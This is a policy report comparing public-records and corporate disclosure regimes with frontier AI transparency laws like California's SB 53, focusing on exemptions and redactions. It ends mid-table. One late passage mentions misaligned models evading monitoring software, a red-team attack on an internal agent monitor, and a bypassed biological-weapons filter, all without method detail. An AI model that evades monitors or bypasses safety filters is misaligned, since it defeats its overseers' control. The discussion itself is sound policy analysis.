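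The last difference is that developers write their disclosures for publication, while officials wrote most government records for other purposes. Bommasani and colleagues found that social media companies could choose which measures to report and how to calculate them, and rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the results. Developers' disclosures should therefore reveal less than government records do.

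A legislature can recover part of the loss by specifying what companies must report. The EU's Digital Services Act required large platforms to publish specific figures, including the number of content moderators by language. X probably would not have volunteered the figures in its first report under the Act, which showed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish.

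### Requests to companies in South Africa

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA) of 2000 lets people request existing records from private bodies as well as public ones. Zulu (2018), in *ATI Network Shadow Report 2018*, explains that someone requesting a private body's record must show that it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". South African courts take this to mean that the requester reasonably needs the record, or would gain a substantial advantage from it. Requesters don't have to show this to get a record from a public body.

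In South Africa, a requester whom a company refuses has no internal appeal, and one who goes to court and loses may have to pay the company's legal costs. Courts there generally don't order people who sue the state over a constitutional right in good faith to pay the state's costs, but *Shadow Report 2017* (Abdullah, 2017) notes that they had not extended this protection to cases against companies. As a result, few people ask companies for records. The Access to Information Network, a coalition of campaign groups and investigative journalists, reported 968 requests over three years, of which only 59 went to private bodies.

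The table combines the outcomes in Abdullah's and Zulu's reports with those in the Access to Information Network's *Shadow Report 2016* (2016). It leaves out requests still pending when each report closed.

| Outcome, August 2015 to July 2018 | Private bodies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests due an answer | 54 | 871 |
| Granted in full or in part | 22 (41%) | 351 (40%) |
| Refused outright | 21 (39%) | 111 (13%) |
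| Ignored | 11 (20%) | 319 (37%) |
| Transferred to another body, or outcome unclear | none | 90 (10%) |

Private and public bodies were equally likely to release some information. When public bodies released nothing, it was mostly because they didn't reply, which suggests disorganization as much as secrecy. Private bodies were about half as likely as public bodies to ignore a request and three times as likely to refuse it. This is consistent with companies having the staff to answer legal demands and using that staff to protect the company's interests.

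The data cover only 54 requests to private bodies, so the true rate of release could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower, and the 2016 report warns against drawing statistics from so few. Two of the reporting periods overlap by two months, so the figures may count some requests twice. The campaigners could also request only those company records that they could tie to a right, while they could ask public bodies for anything. The figures show that companies sometimes release records, but not that they are as open as governments.

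Some of the requests were for records that could embarrass the company. In 2018 the Centre for Environmental Rights, a member of the network, asked several mining companies for records showing whether they were complying with their water licenses. Many companies cooperated. Glencore's South African business insisted that the center had not shown a need for the information, although the center had cited the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Universal Coal asked for almost 3,000 rand, claiming it had spent 85 hours preparing the records. The law requires a company to warn the requester if the work will take more than six hours, but Universal Coal had not. The center negotiated a lower fee.

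Companies' own figures look far better. According to the Information Regulator's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024), private bodies granted 94% of the 122,198 requests they reported receiving, while public bodies granted 78% of 64,728. The 94% covers only the private bodies that chose to file a report, about 1% of registered entities by the count in Daily Maverick (2024). The total also counts a customer's request for an old contract the same as a campaigner's request for pollution data. As with the US release rates, the percentage can be high even if companies often refuse the requests that matter most to the public.

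### A manual that almost everyone wrote and few got right

PAIA also contains a small disclosure mandate. Every public body, and private bodies such as companies, must publish a manual explaining what records they hold and how to request them. In 2024/25 the Information Regulator (2026) inspected 40 private and 40 public bodies, chosen from particular sectors rather than at random. Of these, 37 private and 39 public bodies had written a manual, but only ten of the private manuals and two of the public ones met the legal requirements. Only 29 private and 25 public bodies had put the manual on a website, and 15 public bodies did not make it available at their head office.

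Eight of the ten compliant private manuals came from medical insurance schemes. Only two of 17 law firms had one. Google and TikTok had manuals that did not comply, and Facebook's South African company had only a draft.

According to Acts Online's *Information Regulator Reports on PAIA Compliance and Enforcement* (2025), failing to keep an accessible manual is a criminal offense, but the regulator cannot fine offenders directly and is drafting a proposal to obtain that power. Most organizations got the manual's required contents wrong, even though these are simple and factual. A frontier AI framework requires much more judgment, which leaves more room to fall short.

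Private bodies did better than public ones in this inspection, so the weakness seems to come more from the self-written document and the light enforcement than from companies themselves.

### What companies reported about toxic chemicals

The best-known American disclosure mandate for companies is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Manufacturing plants with at least ten employees had to report each year how many pounds of a listed chemical they released into the air, water and land if they handled more than a set quantity of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each plant, but the law set no limit on releases.

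Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory throughout fell by a little under half. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is decent evidence that publication changed what companies did.

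But the companies supplied the numbers, and the law let them estimate releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared the trends that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA air monitors recorded. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. Monitors also pick up pollution from cars and from plants outside the inventory, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any one company lied. The paper also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were not reporting carefully or honestly.

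Some of the decline came from plants that stopped reporting. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) studied Massachusetts, which collected enough extra data to show when a plant had dropped below the reporting threshold. Up to 40% of the state's reported decline may have come from such plants, whose remaining releases were no longer counted. The American AI laws also rely on a threshold, 10²⁶ training operations. A developer that gets similar capability from less computing power could stop being covered without its models becoming any safer.

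The public still learned far more from the inventory than it had known before, because every plant had to report the same information in the same unit. De Marchi and Hamilton could check those reports only because the EPA ran its own air monitors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025), which California's governor commissioned before SB 53 passed, recommended combining company disclosure with independent verification, an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so it has no equivalent of the EPA's monitors.

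### Why most New York employers posted nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject to the new AI laws. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

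For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 trained students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After a follow-up survey of the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ among other employers.

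These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor in the decision. Each employer makes that assessment itself, so two companies using identical software can reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

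The audits that did appear were suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers can't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. The maximum fine for a violation is $547,500 a year, and a posted audit with poor ratios could help someone win a discrimination suit for much more.

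The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed nothing, the Comptroller's office explained in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

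Null compliance should be rarer under the frontier AI laws, at least for whole documents, because companies know whether they passed 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and outsiders can usually guess. The problem will still affect what the documents contain and which incidents are reported. If California's first annual summary lists no critical safety incidents, the public will be unable to tell whether nothing happened, developers missed what happened, or each company's lawyers decided an event fell just outside the definition.

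### Scores that changed which patients got surgery

Restaurant hygiene grades were once the standard example of disclosure that works. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants post letter grades. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Neighboring counties that had not changed their grading had the same drop.

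The causal evidence on heart surgery report cards is stronger but less encouraging. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Edward Hannan and colleagues in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994).

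Surgeons could improve their scores without operating any better by recording more illnesses, which raised a patient's expected risk, or by turning away the sickest patients. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld's *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% in two years. In a Pennsylvania survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

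David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested the overall effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. They tracked everyone who had a heart attack, as well as those who had surgery, because the wider group included the patients whom surgeons avoided. After publication, bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients, care cost more, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run.

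Later research on publishing hospital death rates was more favorable. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004), David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum found that New York hospitals with high published death rates lost about 10% of their bypass patients over the next year and then improved. Publication can therefore both raise quality and encourage gaming in the same market.

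An AI developer has similar room to improve its score, because it chooses the dangerous-capability tests, how hard to push the model to perform well on them, and the threshold that triggers extra safeguards. A weaker test lowers the reported risk without changing the model. State officials compiled the surgery figures with one formula for every hospital, and surgeons still found ways to game them, so developers that set their own tests will find gaming easier.

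### When disclosure changes what companies do

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer a general account of these successes and failures. They argue that disclosure works through a cycle. Readers must find the information valuable and understandable, and have it when they make a decision, so that some of them choose differently. The company must then notice the changed choices, care about them and be able to respond. Even then, disclosure reduces the risk only if the company responds by fixing the underlying problem.

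The Toxics Release Inventory meets most of these conditions. Reporters could rank local plants by pounds released, investors reacted within a day, and managers could see the share price. It falls short on how companies responded, because a company could reduce its reported releases by more than it reduced its actual pollution.

Local Law 144 fails almost immediately. Trained students struggled to find the audits, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide anything. An applicant who finds a bad impact ratio can only give up on the job or ask for an alternative, which the employer usually doesn't have to provide. Few people will give up on a job for this reason, so employers will see little change in applicants' choices.

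The surgery report cards fit the theory less well. In another Pennsylvania survey, Schneider and Epstein (1998) found that only 12% of bypass patients had known about the report card before their operation, and fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had affected their choice. Yet surgeons changed their behavior a great deal, and professional reputation and fear of a bad score seem to have been enough to motivate them. So a disclosure law may affect a company that merely expects someone to read the results, as the information requests in Delhi affected officials.

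Most chatbot users will not switch to another chatbot because of a biosecurity test result, since the danger is mainly to other people. The same was true of toxic chemicals, where the people at risk were a plant's neighbors rather than its customers. The AI laws will depend on investors, insurers, large customers, journalists and legislators to respond to what companies disclose. Those readers could use test scores that are comparable across companies, but a statement that a developer "takes a rigorous approach" gives them no reason to act.

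### Whether publication serves the public better than requests

The legal scholar David Pozen makes the most developed case for replacing requests with mandatory publication. In *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017), he calls FOIA a "reactionary" form of transparency because agencies disclose information only when someone asks for it. Requesters with time and money benefit most, and at several agencies most requesters are businesses pursuing their own interests. Answering requests takes staff away from other work. The law also exposes domestic agencies to constant scrutiny, while national security agencies and private corporations largely escape it. Pozen would rely more on mandatory publication and other forms of oversight.

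The Toxics Release Inventory supports this view. No individual requester could have assembled comparable figures for thousands of private plants.

The South African evidence counts against Pozen's argument. Campaigners who asked companies for particular records got something 41% of the time, despite a demanding legal test. Nearly every organization had written the mandatory manual, but only about a quarter of the private ones met the law. The mining companies' water records would never have appeared in a general document that each company wrote about itself. Local Law 144 is even harder to square with Pozen's argument, because it replaced requests with publication and let the publisher decide whether to publish.

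Pozen's argument therefore holds for facts that a legislature can name in advance and define precisely, such as pounds of a chemical or the number of moderators per language. It is weaker for facts that nobody thought to list, which come out only if someone has the power to ask for them. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer, which partly fills the gap for officials but not for the public.

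### Which findings carry over

| Finding about governments | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty brings out information that bodies would not volunteer | Yes | The toxics inventory and the EU's platform rules both did this with companies |
| Bodies neglect duties that nobody enforces | Yes | Most South African manuals fell short, and New York City missed most of the possible violations |
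| Sensitive information is harder to get | Yes, and more strongly | Companies face lawsuits as well as embarrassment |
| Some bodies do more than the law requires | Only with adjustment | Companies gain most from volunteering good news |
| A request can change conduct because someone is watching | Only with adjustment | Investors, journalists or regulators must take the place of the individual applicant |
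| Release rates, such as the US figure of 9.5% for full grants | No | The AI laws create no requests to grant or refuse |
| Records show what officials wrote for one another | No | Developers write these documents for publication |

The evidence from companies also refines the earlier prediction that developers will score 1 or 2 out of 4 on dangerous capabilities. That score may average detailed reporting on some tests with vague reporting on others. In New York, nearly all the posted audits were favorable, and developers have the same reason to be selective. They will probably give exact scores when a model falls well below a danger threshold, and only general descriptions when it approaches or crosses one. A reader could check this by following one test through a developer's successive reports to see whether the developer stops giving exact scores as its models approach the threshold.

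## How exemptions grow and what the AI laws already withhold

California, New York and Illinois have all exempted incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from public records requests, even when releasing a report would do no harm. These exemptions are new, and older ones have tended to grow. This exemption creep happens in three ways: legislatures add exemptions in other laws, courts interpret existing ones more broadly, and officials use them more often. The best statistics are on how often officials use exemptions, but court rulings on company secrets probably matter more for AI developers.

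### New exemptions in other laws

FOIA has always had nine exemptions, but Exemption 3 covers anything that another federal statute protects from disclosure. Congress can therefore create a new exemption in a farm or defense bill without amending FOIA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Update on Federal Agencies' Use of Exemption Statutes* (2021) that agencies had relied on more than 250 such statutes between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2019.

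Some of these statutes protect tax returns or grand jury evidence, as most people would expect, but others are less obvious. LaFleur (2003), in *Privacy tops reasons agencies withhold information*, reported that the Department of Agriculture had withheld records under the Watermelon Research and Promotion Act.

A ten-year total shows how widely agencies use these statutes, but not how fast Congress adds them. In 2009, Congress made new ones easier to identify by requiring any later statute to cite Exemption 3 by number in order to count.

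California has so many exemptions scattered across its legal codes that its public records law contains an alphabetical index of them. The California Legislature's *SB 359* (2009), which amended the index, lists adoption records, reports of aviation investigations and trade secrets in air pollution data, each protected by a different code.

Three states enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and all three included new exemptions. California put its exemption in the Business and Professions Code, where someone who reads only the records law could miss it. Illinois amended its Freedom of Information Act directly, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, so requesters can find the exemption in the Act itself.

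### How the Supreme Court widened the exemption for company secrets

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies give the government. From 1974, most federal courts treated commercial information that a company had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or would make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted an easier test for information that companies submit voluntarily, which required only that the company would normally keep it from the public.

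The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food stamp payments every year. After a trial, the judge ordered the department to release the figures, finding that they might help a store's rivals a little but wouldn't cause substantial competitive harm. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association stepped in to appeal.

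The association won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that in 1966 "confidential" meant private or secret, and that the lower courts had invented the competitive harm requirement. Information now qualifies as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

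Sales figures that would have been public under the old test were therefore secret under the new one. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wanted to keep a requirement of genuine harm, warned that agencies would withhold information for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

A 2016 amendment to FOIA may limit the ruling's effect, because it lets agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. But judges disagree about what counts as harm for company records. Some still look for competitive harm, while others think the loss of confidentiality is enough.

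Under the 1974 test, CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models before release, could have withheld a developer's results only with evidence that a rival could use them. Now it may be enough that the developer keeps such results private and that CAISI promised to do the same. A requester could still argue that the results aren't commercial. In 2025 a federal appeals court accepted that argument in a case that the Center for Investigative Reporting brought against the Department of Labor over reports in which government contractors listed their employees by race and sex.

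Courts can also narrow an exemption. Exemption 2 covers agencies' internal personnel rules, but from 1981 the appeals court in Washington let agencies use it to withhold almost any internal document that might help someone break the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about safety maps of a naval explosives depot. Later that year, Congress passed a separate statute that let the Defense Department withhold security information about its critical infrastructure. When a court narrows one exemption, officials may ask the legislature for another.

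### Why privacy exemptions rose from 55,000 uses to 380,000

In the best-documented case of exemptions being used more often, LaFleur found from annual reports that 25 federal agencies cited FOIA's two main privacy exemptions about 55,000 times in 1998 and more than 380,000 times in 2002. One exemption covers personal information in general, and the other covers personal information in law-enforcement records.

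A general increase in requests can't explain this. The two exemptions made up 38% of all the exemptions agencies cited in 1998 and 80% in 2002. These shares imply that uses of all other exemptions combined rose only from about 90,000 to about 95,000. If agencies had been handling more requests of every kind, those uses should have risen sharply too. The GAO also found that the number of requests held steady or fell at most agencies between 1999 and 2001.

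A change in counting explains part of the rise, but less than a fifth of it. The Department of Veterans Affairs began to count people's requests for their own medical records as FOIA requests, and by 2002 it was receiving nearly 1.5 million requests a year. It granted 98% of them, and an agency cites no exemption when it releases everything. Even if the department had cited both privacy exemptions for each of the remaining 30,000 or so requests, it would have added only about 60,000 uses.

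Double counting also inflates the totals. The two exemptions had equal shares in 2002, which suggests that agencies often cited both for the same deleted name. The number of requesters who lost information to privacy claims that year may therefore have been closer to 190,000. Double counting doesn't explain the growth, however, since the shares were also equal in 1998.

Most of the increase must have come from agencies deleting personal details more readily, or from a few large agencies receiving more requests for files full of names. The published figures don't distinguish between the two. Advocates of open government were watching the national security exemption instead, because they expected secrecy to grow after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but use of that exemption did not rise significantly.

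Agencies have kept increasing their use of exemptions since then, as the fall in full grants between 2010 and 2025 shows, although immigration files account for much of that change.

A regulator could watch for the same pattern in AI disclosures by recording how many passages each developer redacts and on what grounds. Without records from the first year, nobody will be able to tell later whether redactions have grown since then.

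### Why company secrets barely appear in the FOIA statistics

Exemption 4, which protects companies' confidential information, made up only 0.68% of the exemptions that federal agencies cited in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice. The share is low because most requesters want files about people, so reviewers mostly delete names and law-enforcement details. It is a poor measure of how often agencies withhold information when someone asks for a company's records.

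Frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports contain few personal details, and the reasons for withholding parts of them will mostly be trade secrets and security. Chemical companies' filings with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are a better guide, because a company writes them, a regulator receives them, and the public has an interest in the risks they describe.

### What chemical companies claimed as confidential

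Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical, and it can mark information in the notice as confidential. The GAO reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that about 95% of these notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. That figure counts a notice that hides only a production volume the same as one that hides almost everything. But the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, calculated in *Off the Books* (2009) that companies had kept secret even the identity of nearly two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 chemicals introduced since 1976.

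At that time a company usually didn't have to justify a confidentiality claim unless the EPA challenged it. Agency officials told the GAO that they challenged only about 14 filings a year because each challenge took so much staff time. They also said that companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims. The EPA presumably picked claims that looked weak, so most of the others may have been sound. Even so, many companies evidently claimed secrecy because they had nothing to lose by doing so.

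The Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of factory pollution, lets a plant hide the name of a chemical only if the plant sends the EPA a written justification with its report, and anyone can petition the agency to review the claim. Companies have made such claims on well under 1% of the forms. The rate is low partly because the inventory covers well-known substances whose use is seldom secret. But the gap between 95% and less than 1% is so large that the duty to justify each claim probably explains some of it.

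Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016 along similar lines. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and state that they have a reasonable basis to expect substantial competitive harm from disclosure. The EPA must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The *Argus Leader* ruling three years later did not remove this harm test.

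Research on fracking suggests that the format of a disclosure also affects how much companies hide. In *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting* (2016), Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu studied a public registry of the chemicals that oil and gas companies pump into wells. Companies withheld about one in six ingredient entries. They withheld about a quarter as many when they listed all the ingredients in a well together, without showing which commercial product each came from, because rivals could no longer work out a product's recipe. An AI law could similarly require a developer to publish a model's score on a dangerous-capability test but let it keep the test questions secret.

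### What SB 53 closes to the public

SB 53 exempts three kinds of records from the California Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents;
- reports on catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models;
- reports from employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and use the law's whistleblower protections.

The exemption covers whole categories of records. The state doesn't have to show that releasing a report would do harm, weigh the public's interest in seeing it, or release the harmless parts. The exemption has no expiry date. It also covers incident reports sent in by members of the public, although they can still publish what they wrote.

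California's constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on access to public records. For these reports, the legislature explained that releasing some of the information could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some passages for some time. It doesn't justify withholding the date of an incident, or anything about response plans once the response is over. The legislature didn't mention trade secrets either, so the exemption is much wider than the reason it gave.

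Elected officials may also receive incomplete reports. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. The news organization CalMatters noted that legislators may receive redacted copies.

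The state's anonymized annual summaries will contain even less, because the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General will publish a similar summary of employee reports. If officials apply these rules cautiously, they could reduce a year's events to a single number.

The office could still publish an account of an incident if it considered the account safe to release. An exemption from the California Public Records Act normally removes the public's right to a record without forbidding the agency to release it. SB 53 orders the office to restrict access to the internal-use reports, but it contains no such order for incident reports. The office would have little reason to publish, however, since nobody can make it do so and the company might object.

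### What developers may cut from the documents they publish

SB 53 lets a developer redact its framework and transparency reports when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The word "necessary" sets a fairly high standard, and a developer can't redact a bad test result merely because it is embarrassing.

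The statute doesn't define "trade secret," but California's general definition covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The questions in a privately developed test might qualify, and so might the methods a company uses to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A failing score is harder to defend as a trade secret, because a rival would gain little from it except material for advertising.

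Martinez (2025) points out that the clause mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. But a framework may also describe things the developer has promised other companies it will keep confidential, such as a supplier's security product or an outside evaluator's methods. The developer could argue that other laws require it to redact this material, though Martinez thinks it is still unclear what justification would be enough.

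SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail a developer must give when it describes and justifies a redaction. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have removed proprietary information." If the developer instead writes "We have removed two paragraphs on how testers bypassed the biological-weapons filter, because the method still works on released models," readers learn that testers bypassed the filter and that the developer hasn't fixed the problem, without learning how to do it themselves.

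No official has to check these justifications. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, so the Attorney General could obtain it in a lawsuit. A court might decide that an over-redacted document isn't the "compliant document" the law requires, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. But only the Attorney General can sue, so a reader who objects to a redaction in a framework has to persuade that office to act, whereas a FOIA requester can challenge a deletion on their own. After five years, the developer may delete the unredacted text, which would make the redactions impossible to check.

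### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied most of California's rules on secrecy. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the amendments that produced the final law, has the same grounds for redaction, duty to describe each redaction and five-year retention period as California's law. The bill also exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from the state's records law, and any report the state passes to another government body remains exempt there. It has no matching exemption for employee reports.

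The Assembly text seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use made "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to file those reports is in section 1422. New York appears to have moved the duty when it adapted California's law but kept the old section order in the exemption. If the signed law has the same wording, a requester could argue that these reports aren't exempt. A court might well treat this as an obvious slip. The state could also still rely on its general exemption for trade secrets, but it would then have to justify withholding each report.

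Illinois also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, but more will be public there than in the other two states because developers must publish a redacted copy of the annual audit report. The audit could also check redactions, if the auditor compared the public version of a framework with the full text and said whether each deletion was justified. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act, which leaves unclear how closely auditors will look at redactions. Auditors have time to develop a method, since the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

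Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a company can remove material from its public summaries to avoid weakening its safeguards or to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets", and the code doesn't require the company to mark or justify what it removed. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information it receives from developers.

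However, European law has a public-interest override, which the three states' exemptions for incident reports lack. Under the 2001 regulation on access to documents, an EU institution can't withhold a record to protect commercial interests if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The regulation also limits most exceptions to 30 years, though commercial secrets can be withheld for longer.

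In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release unpublished safety studies of the weedkiller glyphosate. The court applied related rules on environmental information, which presume an overriding public interest in releasing information that relates to emissions into the environment, and it decided that the studies qualified. There is no such presumption for AI, so someone who asked for a developer's full safety framework would have to prove the public interest. The case still shows that a company's safety tests can become public even when the company considers them confidential.

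### The case for secrecy

Some of what developers want to withhold would be dangerous to publish. A report might describe a prompt that made a model explain how to grow a virus, or a flaw in the software that detects theft of model weights. Anyone could use that information until the developer fixed the problem, and some problems have no quick fix. A law that forced companies to release everything immediately would make such misuse more likely.

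*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these risks. It covers models that companies use internally for sensitive work such as AI research. The paper supports much more disclosure than current laws require, but it also identifies several good reasons for secrecy.

Security is one reason to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes how a model behaves from the safeguards that detect when the model or a user does something forbidden. A company can usually describe its training methods without exposing a weakness, but describing its monitoring software could help an attacker or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) evade that software.

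Disclosure could also expose commercial secrets. If a company revealed how much of its computing power it devotes to internal research, rivals could infer its strategy and might learn of a new model long before its release. They might also speed up their own research in response, so a disclosure meant to protect the public could make it less safe.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss how companies may withhold information to avoid bad publicity about weak safety practices. This reason deserves less sympathy, because the public has a strong interest in knowing about those practices. SB 53 rightly leaves reputation out of its grounds for redaction. In practice, though, a document that reveals a weak safeguard usually also reveals how to exploit it, so a company can often find an acceptable reason to withhold an embarrassing fact.

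They propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted outside experts the full account through secure channels. Some facts could become public after a short delay, and a company could report its use of computing power as a proportion or trend. Outside experts can also improve security. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

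This division is sensible, and the state laws already roughly follow it. The difficulty is deciding which facts belong in the public version. Charnock and colleagues accept that, for now, the companies will decide. The chemical filings show what tends to happen when companies choose what to keep secret and nobody reviews their choices.

### xAI's suit against California's training-data law

A court may soon decide how far trade secrets protect AI companies from disclosure laws. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013, a separate statute from SB 53, has required generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general on December 29, 2025. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely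 because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

In January, xAI asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company argued the law is too vague and forces it to give up valuable property without compensation. xAI also says the law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to publish information. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request in March. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win.

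The property argument has some support in earlier cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes data after promising to keep it confidential. But a company that submitted data when the law already allowed disclosure had no such claim. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because the law threatened to destroy the tobacco companies' trade secrets. The argument's strength against training data summaries is therefore likely to depend heavily on how much they reveal. A general description of training data sources reveals much less about how a product is made than a list of ingredients does.

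The speech argument could affect more laws, since every disclosure mandate compels a company to publish something. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief supporting the state, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court hearing xAI's case, blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content such as hate speech. Factual statements about training data are less controversial, but a framework in which a developer must give its opinion of catastrophic risks might be closer to the law the court blocked.

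The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so California can enforce its training data law for now. If xAI wins on trade secrets alone, SB 53 should be fairly safe, because it lets developers redact them. A broad ruling on compelled speech would threaten the frameworks and transparency reports in all three states.

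### A drafting checklist

A drafter can keep dangerous details secret without exempting whole categories of records. The table applies five checks to SB 53's exemption for incident reports, the records from which the public would learn the most about real danger.

| Check | SB 53 now | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
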